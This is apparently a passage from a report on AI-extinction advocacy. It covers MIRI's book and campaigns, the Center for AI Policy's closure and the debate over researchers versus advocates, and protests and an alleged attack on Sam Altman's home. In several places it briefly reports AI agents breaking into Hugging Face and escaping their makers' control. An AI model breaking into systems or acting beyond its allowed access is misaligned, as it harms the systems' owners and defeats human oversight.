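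For 2026, MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations such as administration. Excluding operations, outreach gets 58%, close to an even split. But most of the research is on governance, such as how inspectors could check what computer chips are doing. That work may make a treaty campaign more credible to officials, though it adds little to the technical case that superintelligence would be lethal. For that case, MIRI relies mainly on its earlier work and other people's papers.

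### A slow first year

The first year went less well than MIRI had hoped. Howe reports that MIRI missed its planned launch dates for a new website, partly because of trouble with web developers and changes of plan, but mostly because the text was hard to write. The writers were trying to explain upsetting and fairly technical ideas to people who knew little about the subject, while meeting MIRI's standards of precision.

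The staff also disagreed about who their audience was. Senior staff knew the many ways that clever, technically minded readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while some of the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By the spring, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. A staff retreat resolved part of the dispute, and MIRI began testing messages and interviewing people at length to resolve the rest. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. Media demand for interviews had also fallen since 2023.

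A reader of MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update complained that it contained "barely any details" of what the institute had done. A member of the communications team agreed that the update was light on details, said that much of the year had gone into "revving up", and thought it reasonable for donors to wait.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The main project MIRI had been keeping quiet about was a popular book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with methods like today's. They stress that engineers grow modern AI more than they craft it. An automated process adjusts a network until it performs well, and nobody chooses its goals line by line.

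MIRI's free explainer from the same year, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), *The Problem*, sets out the institute's case in five claims.

1. AI will not stop improving at the human level.
2. A superintelligent AI is very likely to behave as though it has goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
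5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

The first four claims lead to extinction only if all of them are true. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance of extinction at about 66% if anyone builds such a machine. To reach 95%, they would need an average confidence of nearly 99% in each claim. A reader can therefore agree with every claim and still find the title too certain.

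MIRI reported that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. It did not say how many copies had sold, but said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The book's unusually varied endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Interviews with the authors had millions of views.

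These figures measure reach, and some of them also measure the enthusiasm of people who already agreed. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2026) told supporters that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the bestseller list. A launch-week purchase by a longtime LessWrong reader counts as much towards the ranking as one by someone new to the subject.

Evidence that the book changed minds is weaker. MIRI's staff found strangers and friends more aware of the danger, and noticed that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. MIRI also cites the uncontrolled survey at Soares's Harvard talk. The appeal said MIRI still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked, so MIRI had spent most of two years on persuasion without giving anyone that job. When donors pressed for more evidence, a staff member replied in the comments on the MIRI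 fundraiser that the next projects would be so different from earlier ones that "it's hard to draw on the past".

Some people did change their minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post about the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors, so "the least I can do is update". But he already knew them and was about to debate Soares at a conference, so his post doesn't show that the book persuades people who are new to the subject.

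MIRI said several members of Congress had told it the book affected their thinking, and that its meetings with policymakers had become more productive. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, and one of the governance researchers addressed scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note in their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

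None of this is a law or a treaty. MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who told an online forum that April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". Sanders was sympathetic to MIRI's cause, so his statement is fairly strong evidence that MIRI's access to politicians had not yet led to action.

### What the reviewers said

MIRI described journalists' reactions as polarised. Stephen Marche compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, while the *New Yorker* listed it among the year's best books, according to the encyclopedia entry of the same name. The *Times* also published a profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), which opens with him telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. MIRI had said it didn't want to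 make Yudkowsky more famous, but promoting a book he had co-written made that hard to avoid.

Several reviewers thought the danger was real but the authors were too sure of it. Shariatmadari (2025) pointed out in the *Guardian* (*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he added that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and he thought that anyone who cares about the future has a responsibility to read the book. The old prediction evidently hurt Yudkowsky's credibility with this reviewer, who still took the subject seriously.

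Another sympathetic book review, on LessWrong, proposed correcting the title to "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies." The reviewer still thought it highly unwise to build superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Kraus, writing for the national-security site Lawfare, also treated the argument as unrefuted but dependent on open questions.

Will MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith, two philosophers who have long taken AI risk seriously, went further and rejected much of the book's reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists both among the book's critics. MacAskill thought the book relied too heavily on a comparison between training an AI and biological evolution, and on an assumption that progress would suddenly jump. Carlsmith argued that an AI with quite alien motives might still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, which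 challenges the step from "wrong goals" to "lethal". A person could accept either criticism and still think that superintelligence has, say, a 10% chance of killing everyone.

The harshest critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, had a commercial interest in the debate because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to have AI take over most human jobs. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is their reply to people who say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world. Their main complaint is that nobody can test this prediction before the catastrophe happens.

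This is partly fair, since nobody can observe a superintelligence yet. But people can check the claim that companies don't fully control what they train, and the evidence for it became much stronger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss these events in their anniversary post. The incidents support the book's account of how AI companies work, but they don't show that the agents wanted to harm people or that a more capable system would kill everyone.

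### Bluntness, certainty and the size of the demand

Yudkowsky defended the book's tone by saying that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist. He told Semafor that some people might be turned off, but that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). Mitchell Howe takes a similar view in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. He worries that readers will mistake an engaging style for marketing and start looking for hidden motives, and says that MIRI's writers are "barely in the persuasion business at all".

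The blogger Scott Alexander gives some evidence in his book review that frankness earns support. He recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it rather than groups with more Harvard graduates or more famous scientists, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander describes MIRI's members as loosely organised and weird, and says that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. An organisation with clear views obviously appeals to such people, but their confusion also makes it easy for them to mistake its clarity for knowledge.

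The arguments for bluntness mostly support saying what one believes, but they don't show that the belief is correct. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, although he later said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. The 10% statement is as plain as anything in the book, and a government could take drastic action because of it. In the 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's public statements, his defenders said that changing one's apparent confidence is a kind of lying. That argument counts against advice that Yudkowsky sound less sure than he is, but it doesn't address MacAskill's view that Yudkowsky should *be* less sure.

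Critics also worry that when MIRI demands something few governments would accept, people who ask for smaller measures look like extremists too. MIRI thinks the smaller measures wouldn't save anyone. Most of this dispute is about how much good a compromise would do.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and a worldwide halt would cut it to 10%. If MIRI's campaign raises the chance of a halt by three percentage points, it reduces the risk by 0.03 × 40, or 1.2 percentage points. Meanwhile, other groups are promoting a law on reporting AI incidents, which has a 50% chance of passing. If the law would cut the risk to 48%, losing that chance would add 1 point of risk, so MIRI's campaign would do more good than harm even if it stopped the law from passing. If the law would cut the risk to 45%, losing that chance would add 2.5 points, and the campaign would backfire if it lowered the law's chance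 of passing by more than 24 percentage points.

Nobody has measured that last number, and it might have the opposite sign, because a senator who has just been asked to shut down all frontier AI may find incident reporting modest by comparison. In June 2026 Anthropic said it favoured having the ability to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that society and alignment research could catch up. That is close to the off-switch MIRI had requested two years earlier. MIRI welcomed the statement and asked supporters to press their representatives for an international halt. MIRI may have made it easier for a company to take this position, but Anthropic had also just built a model with alarming hacking abilities, which could easily have been reason enough.

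### What changed in 2026

The campaign did not drive donors away. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the December appeal raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That was short of the $6 million target but was MIRI's best fundraiser to date. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

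About 350 people gave to the appeal. The 195 new donors among them gave about $685,000, which was 38% of the direct donations and about 4% of the $16.3 million total. More than 60% of the total came from Moskovitz, who had funded AI safety work for years through Coefficient Giving. The book may have encouraged him to give to MIRI in particular, but it had not yet brought the institute a large new source of money, unless the anonymous donor was one.

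MIRI also broadened its subject matter while keeping its demand for a halt. In June it announced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers who came for the other topics would become more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger. This fits the message tests in which more familiar worries came first and extinction last.

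The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference that summer. MIRI also rewrote two of the team's longer works for general readers. One was a draft treaty for halting frontier AI, so people who had dismissed a ban as too vague now had a specific text to criticise.

MIRI also moved towards the kind of organising it had declined to invest in two years before. It now asks readers to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 other people also pledge. This condition removes the fear of turning up to an embarrassingly small protest, but it also means the march may never happen. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, the marchers would call for an international treaty banning superintelligence.

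In November MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign with outdoor advertisements in New York and a short film that they planned to show in cinemas. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. The first of its seven terms is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", followed by an account of the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

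In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject, because it never defines superintelligence and appeals to viewers' feelings about extinction, which most people already agree would be bad, without explaining why AI would cause it. One commenter replied that viewers distrust AI companies and know the idea from *The Terminator*, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes before the argument. Another thought almost any advertising was better than none, because a lack of it suggests that few people really care.

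The summer's focus groups give rcc some support. Conservatives doubted a warning that relied on famous names, but found catastrophe much more plausible after hearing what OpenAI's agents had done. The website tells that story in its first term, but rcc says a cinema audience would have to go home and look it up.

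## The Center for AI Policy and the dispute over three researchers per advocate

While MIRI was preparing to ask for a worldwide halt, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was asking Congress for a law on safety audits. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that congressional staff tended to stare blankly and end the meeting when his lobbyists raised a ban or a pause, but invited CAIP back when the lobbyists talked about audits. The group ran out of money in 2025, after two years. Green-Lowe put much of the blame on a movement that, by his count, employed more than three AI governance researchers for every person trying to get a policy adopted.

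### Four hundred meetings in Washington

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Most of them left soon after the first professionals arrived that winter. Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer, joined to work on legislation and ended up running the group. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and did not reach ten until January 2025.

CAIP published a model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI to get private safety audits, and would let a small government office block a release if the audit looked inadequate. It would also let groups of people sue after a disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage, make wholesalers report large sales of AI chips, and give officials emergency powers against a system that was escaping human control.

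By its own count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, ran 20 events and published 14 research papers. Much of the work was explaining basic facts. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The director of one district office asked for something explaining what a data centre was.

Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing a bill that would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. So it did some work that others had neglected, but a former employee later admitted that nobody really knew how much difference it had made.

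CAIP's costs were modest. Impala, a website with data on nonprofits, lists expenses of $301,500 for the 2024 filing year, and by spring 2025 CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten. Legis1, which follows Congress, puts CAIP's disclosed lobbying spending at $531,720 from 2024 to mid-2025, or about $1,300 for each of the 406 meetings. If all of CAIP's spending over two years is counted, probably no more than $1.9 million, each meeting cost up to $4,700.

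CAIP had two full-time lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Not all of them opposed safety rules, and some presumably wanted subsidies or protection for musicians, but CAIP was competing with all of them for the same staffers' time. Green-Lowe estimated that an average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

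### Why the money stopped

In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It applied without success to Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and several others, and by May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month. In June CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It says restarting would take about $150,000 a month, with at least six months' money (about $900,000) in hand.

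Funders told Green-Lowe that they had better opportunities, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that they had heard from others that CAIP was not worth funding. None gave him a specific criticism. One reader of his public appeal thought this was normal, because a funder has little to gain from criticising a group openly. But it left ordinary donors wondering whether the best-informed funders had all turned CAIP down because of something they knew.

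The former employee came to think CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than he first believed. It had lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. The staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Nobody he consulted thought CAIP had done harm overall.

Green-Lowe gives his own explanation at the end of his seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He argues that the big funders employ mostly academic researchers, who don't see the value of advocacy, and that they assess grants too informally. The second complaint is a little awkward for him, because CAIP benefited from that informality in 2024.

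Tax law also made it harder for CAIP to raise money. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may lobby without limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. An ordinary American charity, a 501(c)(3), may do only limited lobbying. According to *stop donating to ai safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most private foundations cannot give significant sums to groups like CAIP, and Coefficient Giving can but worries about its reputation. The post found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund appeared to have made in 2025. A commenter named five more, each over $1 million, and the post's author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method. The correction did less to weaken the point about lobbying groups, since the author believed that all five recipients were ordinary charities. The only notable grant to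 a 501(c)(4) the author found was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason for caution unrelated to tax when he wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether to speed it up or slow it down. By 2023 he had a list of policies that he tentatively thought would help. A funder who is unsure which laws are good has a reason to pay for research first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did support CAIP, although it is wary of inflaming public debate.

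### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe sorted the staff of American AI governance organisations by job title, using the organisations' websites and some help from LinkedIn. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or "engagement" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He did not publish the list, because some of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but offered to show it to people with a specific concern.

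He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and people who recruit for the field or run its conferences. He also left out CAIP, which he expected to close. The table shows how other choices would change the ratio. The last row is hypothetical because nobody has published the share of researchers who do such work.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
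|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Assume researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half an advocate's effectiveness | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| Assume a fifth of researchers draft bills or run polls, and call them advocates | 162 | 96.25 | 1.7 |

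Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, so the broad finding is fairly safe. The exact ratio is much less certain and depends most on how policy drafting is classified. A policy analyst who writes model legislation counts as a researcher by job title, but Green-Lowe wants the field to do more of that work. The count also covers only the United States. It excludes the Future of Life Institute's European fellows, for example, and the institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 appear in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, so some of the excluded Europeans may well be advocates.

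The ratio reappeared in July 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA. The post's summary refers to about 3.6 researchers per advocate "in US AI safety", but a footnote shows that the figure comes from Green-Lowe's 2025 count of governance staff. Including technical researchers would make the ratio much higher.

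The former CAIP employee made a rough estimate of spending instead of staff. He was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of spending on AI safety went to lobbying and similar advocacy. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave him a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year. Even 15% is below the 22% of staff whom Green-Lowe counted as advocates, mainly because the $800 million includes technical research.

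### Surveyors and carpenters

Green-Lowe argues that a company that releases an AI model early keeps most of the profit and glory, while the public bears most of the harm if the model is dangerous. He thinks people already understand this incentive problem well enough, and that solving it takes political effort.

He then ranks work by its distance from the solution. Legislators, regulators and judges can change a company's incentives directly. Advocates are one step away, because they try to persuade those officials. People who draft bills are two steps away, people who comment on others' proposals are three, and people who write general papers on AI risk are at least four. He gives the example of a 73-page report by RAND, a policy research institute, on extinction risk. The report mostly recommends further research and contains no requests to particular officials.

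He argues that a builder with 1,000 carpenters should hire a surveyor, but two friends building a house should both pick up hammers. A surveyor is useful in both cases, but the benefit grows with the number of carpenters.

A simple model partly supports him. Suppose each advocate achieves one unit of progress alone, and each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With *A* advocates and *R* researchers, the total is *A* × (1 + *R*/100). The 56 advocates and 202 researchers in his count would achieve about 169 units. The same 258 people would achieve about 320 if 179 of them were advocates and 79 were researchers. A different percentage would change the best split, but advocates would always make up at least half of the group.

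The calculation assumes that research is useful only to the American advocates it counts. But a paper can also help officials in Brussels, civil servants whom no advocate has met, or a company that adopts a safety measure voluntarily. The calculation also assumes that the advocates are pushing for the right policies.

### Known remedies that companies don't use

Segerie would like the American ratio to be one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. By Green-Lowe's staff count, the first would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy, and the second about 138. Segerie warns readers to discount his argument because his think tank does advocacy, but he offers his own evidence that decision-makers rarely hear about catastrophic risks.

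Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number has been doubling roughly every five and a half months. That growth is partly good news for advocates, but it continued for a year after the Center for AI Policy closed.

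His most striking figure needed a correction because it suggested that almost nobody had raised loss of control in a United Nations consultation on AI. CeSIA searched the 1,534 submissions and found "cyber" in 518 and "takeover" in one. A commenter who had an AI model read the submissions, instead of searching for exact words, found that 108 of them, still only 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie rechecked the submissions and replied that only about ten discussed it in terms of extinction or human disempowerment.

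Segerie's best argument is that companies ignore remedies that already exist. He cites ratings by SaferAI, another French group, in which the highest score for any company's risk management was 35%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 59%. Closing that gap requires no new ideas, which supports the case for advocacy. But no company was doing what would earn the remaining 41 points, and at least some of those will take research.

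He also quotes estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, that the chance of an AI takeover is about 45% if the world carries on much as it is and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to 19%. Even with that change, his estimates imply that political will could remove more than half the risk. But they are one person's judgement, and the lower one assumes a treaty that advocates are a long way from getting.

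### When advocates push the wrong law

Research usually fails by wasting time and money, while advocacy can fail by making an issue partisan or producing a bad law. A bad law is harder to ignore than a weak paper, and American laws are hard to remove. On average, each two-year Congress fully repeals fewer than one. Research also has risks, because work intended for safety can make AI more capable. The human-feedback technique that Paul Christiano helped develop for safety, for example, also made ChatGPT more useful.

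Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Passing it without knowing which will happen would do 1 unit of good on average. If research could reveal the answer first, and advocates dropped the bill when it would do harm, the average would rise to 7. In this case most of the value comes from the research, even though it is several steps away from Congress.

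Green-Lowe replies that the best proposals are clearly good, because they mostly make a company get a second opinion before it releases a billion-dollar model. He compares them to rules on flame-retardant pyjamas for children, which companies had no incentive to make on their own. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because manufacturers met the American rules of the 1970s by treating much of the sleepwear with a chemical called Tris. The government banned Tris from children's clothing in 1977, when tests showed that it caused cancer in animals. The fire rule may still have been right, but making it safe took more research.

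According to Segerie, the policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that governments in a hurry will lock in a bad approach. Segerie answers that doing nothing is much riskier when the chance of takeover is about 50%. This is a good reply for people who accept that estimate, but Ball does not. Segerie also says that AI policy is already partisan and flawed. It could still become more partisan.

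President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI may be an example of advocacy backfiring. One reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that safety advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the party in power, and that Republicans turned against them simply because Biden had adopted them. Trump later repealed the order. Green-Lowe thought the Republican opposition was shallow and blamed the use of an executive order, which needs no votes from the other party. His rule was to insist that any bill have sponsors from both parties. He concluded that bipartisan advocacy is harmless, which goes too far, but his rule does remove one of the easiest ways to do harm.

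Politicians also need something specific to adopt. Green-Lowe thinks the movement wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from Altman and Yoshua Bengio alarmed Congress, because it had neither a concrete bill nor a network of lobbyists to promote one. That is a reason to draft more legislation as well as to lobby more. Segerie mentions Richard Ngo's related worry that raising awareness without concrete proposals leads people to race to build AI and start new laboratories like OpenAI.

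CAIP's main plan was to have a bill and relationships ready for the next crisis. It closed 13 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Other groups were still lobbying at the time, so it is hard to say what Congress missed without CAIP.

### Who could change jobs

In his carpentry example, Green-Lowe allows six months for retraining. But he says the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and can read their reactions, and he thinks such people are uncommon among those who chose to spend their days reading and writing. CAIP hired experienced congressional staff and taught them about AI risk, but it still had people in the wrong jobs.

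One of Segerie's critics suggested that researchers outside the top tier should consider moving into advocacy if they meet a minimum standard for it. Segerie thinks the standard is lower than people assume, particularly when a technical person works with someone who knows the institutions. ControlAI had one person working on the Canadian Parliament. He persuaded a cross-party group of members to sign ControlAI's statement and helped bring about hearings on superintelligence.

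It is unclear whether the field lacks advocates or jobs for them. In a comment on *stop donating to ai safety research*, a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wrote that they wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two openings in up to a year of looking. The former CAIP employee, however, had heard that skilled people funders could trust were scarcer than money. Both accounts may be true if funders want people they already know.

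Researchers can also reach people whom advocates can't. A participant in the discussion of Green-Lowe's series argued that Bengio has more influence than many dedicated advocates, and that good research might persuade another scientist of his stature. Green-Lowe agreed about the value of the first such convert but thought the tenth was "mostly just a statistic in a survey". If the aim was to recruit eminent scientists, he said, researchers should find out what those scientists were unsure about and study that.

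### Minutes per dollar

In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos. They estimated how many minutes people spent watching each channel, adjusted the total for the audience and the quality of the message, and divided it by the cost. For example, a $50,000 video that a million people watch for five minutes each scores 100 viewer-minutes per dollar before adjustment.

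The measure helps donors compare similar channels by how much attention each holds for the same money, but it does not show whether anybody changed their mind. It is less useful for comparing a video with lobbying. If CAIP's 406 meetings lasted half an hour each, they came to about 12,000 minutes, at around $150 a minute when the group's whole budget is counted. The hypothetical video is more than 15,000 times cheaper per minute, but that does not make it a substitute for meeting a senator's adviser.

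Longer contact doesn't guarantee persuasion either. Segerie cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. Funders who dislike paying two groups to say the same thing may therefore be cutting repetition that advocacy needs. CAIP did meet with most of the relevant staff about once a quarter.

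### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the hardest work to place in either of Green-Lowe's two columns. It describes, month by month, how companies use AI to speed up their own research, and then lets readers choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other the leading company slows down and people keep control. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, also sat on CAIP's board, according to Impala.

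The scenario was very widely read, including by Vice President JD Vance. The participant who had mentioned Bengio cited it as evidence for research, which made up most of the work on it and which the participant thought was essential to its success. Green-Lowe called it an advocacy document. It had a green button for the good ending and a red one for the bad, enough detail for a White House official to imagine acting on it, and the supporting research on separate pages for anyone still interested. Both descriptions are accurate, and in a field this small, the choice between them affects the ratio of researchers to advocates. Reclassifying five people from research to advocacy would lower it from 3.6 to 3.3.

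Another participant pointed out that Vance had read the scenario, but that this was a long way from changing any policy. The participant thought the authors should now spend less time on research and more on meetings with the 100 to 1,000 people who matter most, but credited their years of research for much of the success. The participant noted that many professional lobbyists cannot answer when a staffer asks why engineers don't simply program in the right goals. Segerie similarly says he uses one research paper, on AI models that misbehave in tests, in all his presentations to officials.

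The date in the title helps explain why officials paid attention, since politicians rarely prioritize a problem they expect to arrive after they leave office. The date is also a risk, because readers may remember the year and forget any odds attached to it. The *Guardian*'s reviewer was still citing Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology 15 years after its deadline passed.

Segerie wants more public predictions, because people who have been right can point to their record. He thinks safety researchers missed a chance to gain credit when AI began solving well-known open problems in mathematics. But he also complains that officials don't seem to care about forecasters' track records. If so, a correct prediction does little to help a forecaster, and a wrong one can still be embarrassing. The decisive year in *AI 2027* has not yet begun. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second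 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029.

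## Protests, blockades and violence against AI companies

People who can't get a meeting with policymakers can still protest outside AI companies' offices. PauseAI and Stop AI both do this, and both fear that AI will cause human extinction. PauseAI organises lawful marches for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban, and its members block office doors and expect to be arrested. Since April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, critics have also blamed peaceful campaigners for violence.

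### Marchers and blockaders

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped organise the march, called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. The marchers wanted the heads of the leading companies to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI sees as the first step towards binding international regulation. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the crowd that they had different concerns, including safety, labour and art, but all agreed that AI should slow down. A broad coalition can attract more people, but a company or minister may find it harder to know what would satisfy the protesters.

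Some supporters hope that the protests will keep doubling in size every seven months, until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. Starting from 300 people, that would take nearly 12 doublings, or almost seven years, so the plan works only if dangerous AI is at least that far away.

The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco that July had a more precise demand. Its organisers asked the chief executive of every major laboratory to commit to a pause if all the other major laboratories credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined because of this demand, and says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The condition addresses the companies' usual objection that stopping alone would only help their rivals. It also makes the commitment easy to make,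 since a chief executive could agree and never have to stop.

Stop AI thinks a small group can put direct pressure on a company. In October 2024 it planned to barricade OpenAI's entrance peacefully, return after each arrest, and continue until a court kept its members in custody. Its members would plead necessity at trial, a defence for breaking the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They hoped that winning would leave them legally free to continue the blockades, and that their willingness to go to jail would encourage a worried public to act.

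The group also announced that the chance of extinction from human-level AI was above 99%, arguing that nobody could prove such an AI would never pursue a lethal goal. But the lack of a safety proof is not evidence that disaster is almost certain. A reader warned the organisers that people would check the figure, find that few experts believed it, and dismiss the rest of the argument.

On 22 February 2025 Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. A jury convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading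 OpenAI HQ* reported that she had been prepared to serve time if it helped to spread the group's warnings. A judge later sentenced her to jail.

The blockades haven't visibly slowed OpenAI. Gazetteer SF also found that Stop AI had struggled to win support in San Francisco, even as public opposition to data centres grew. The group has kept protesting. On 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside the company's headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Police arrested four people for blocking the doors, including Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter, as Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*.

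### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious attack happened on 10 April 2026. According to an FBI agent's affidavit (Villalobos 2026, *Criminal Complaint*), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. Around 80 minutes later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on him.

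The document is the main evidence of his motive. In the first part, according to Villalobos, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of people who apparently ran or invested in AI companies. He titled the second part "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Villalobos mentions no campaign group.

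Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and had acted because of "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to The Washington Times (2026). At a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he was trying to change public policy or coerce officials.

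If he wrote the document, he was clearly afraid of extinction, but it is much harder to know what he would have done without that fear. He might have stayed at home, or his illness might have led him to fear some other danger in the news.

### Other threats, and what is known about them

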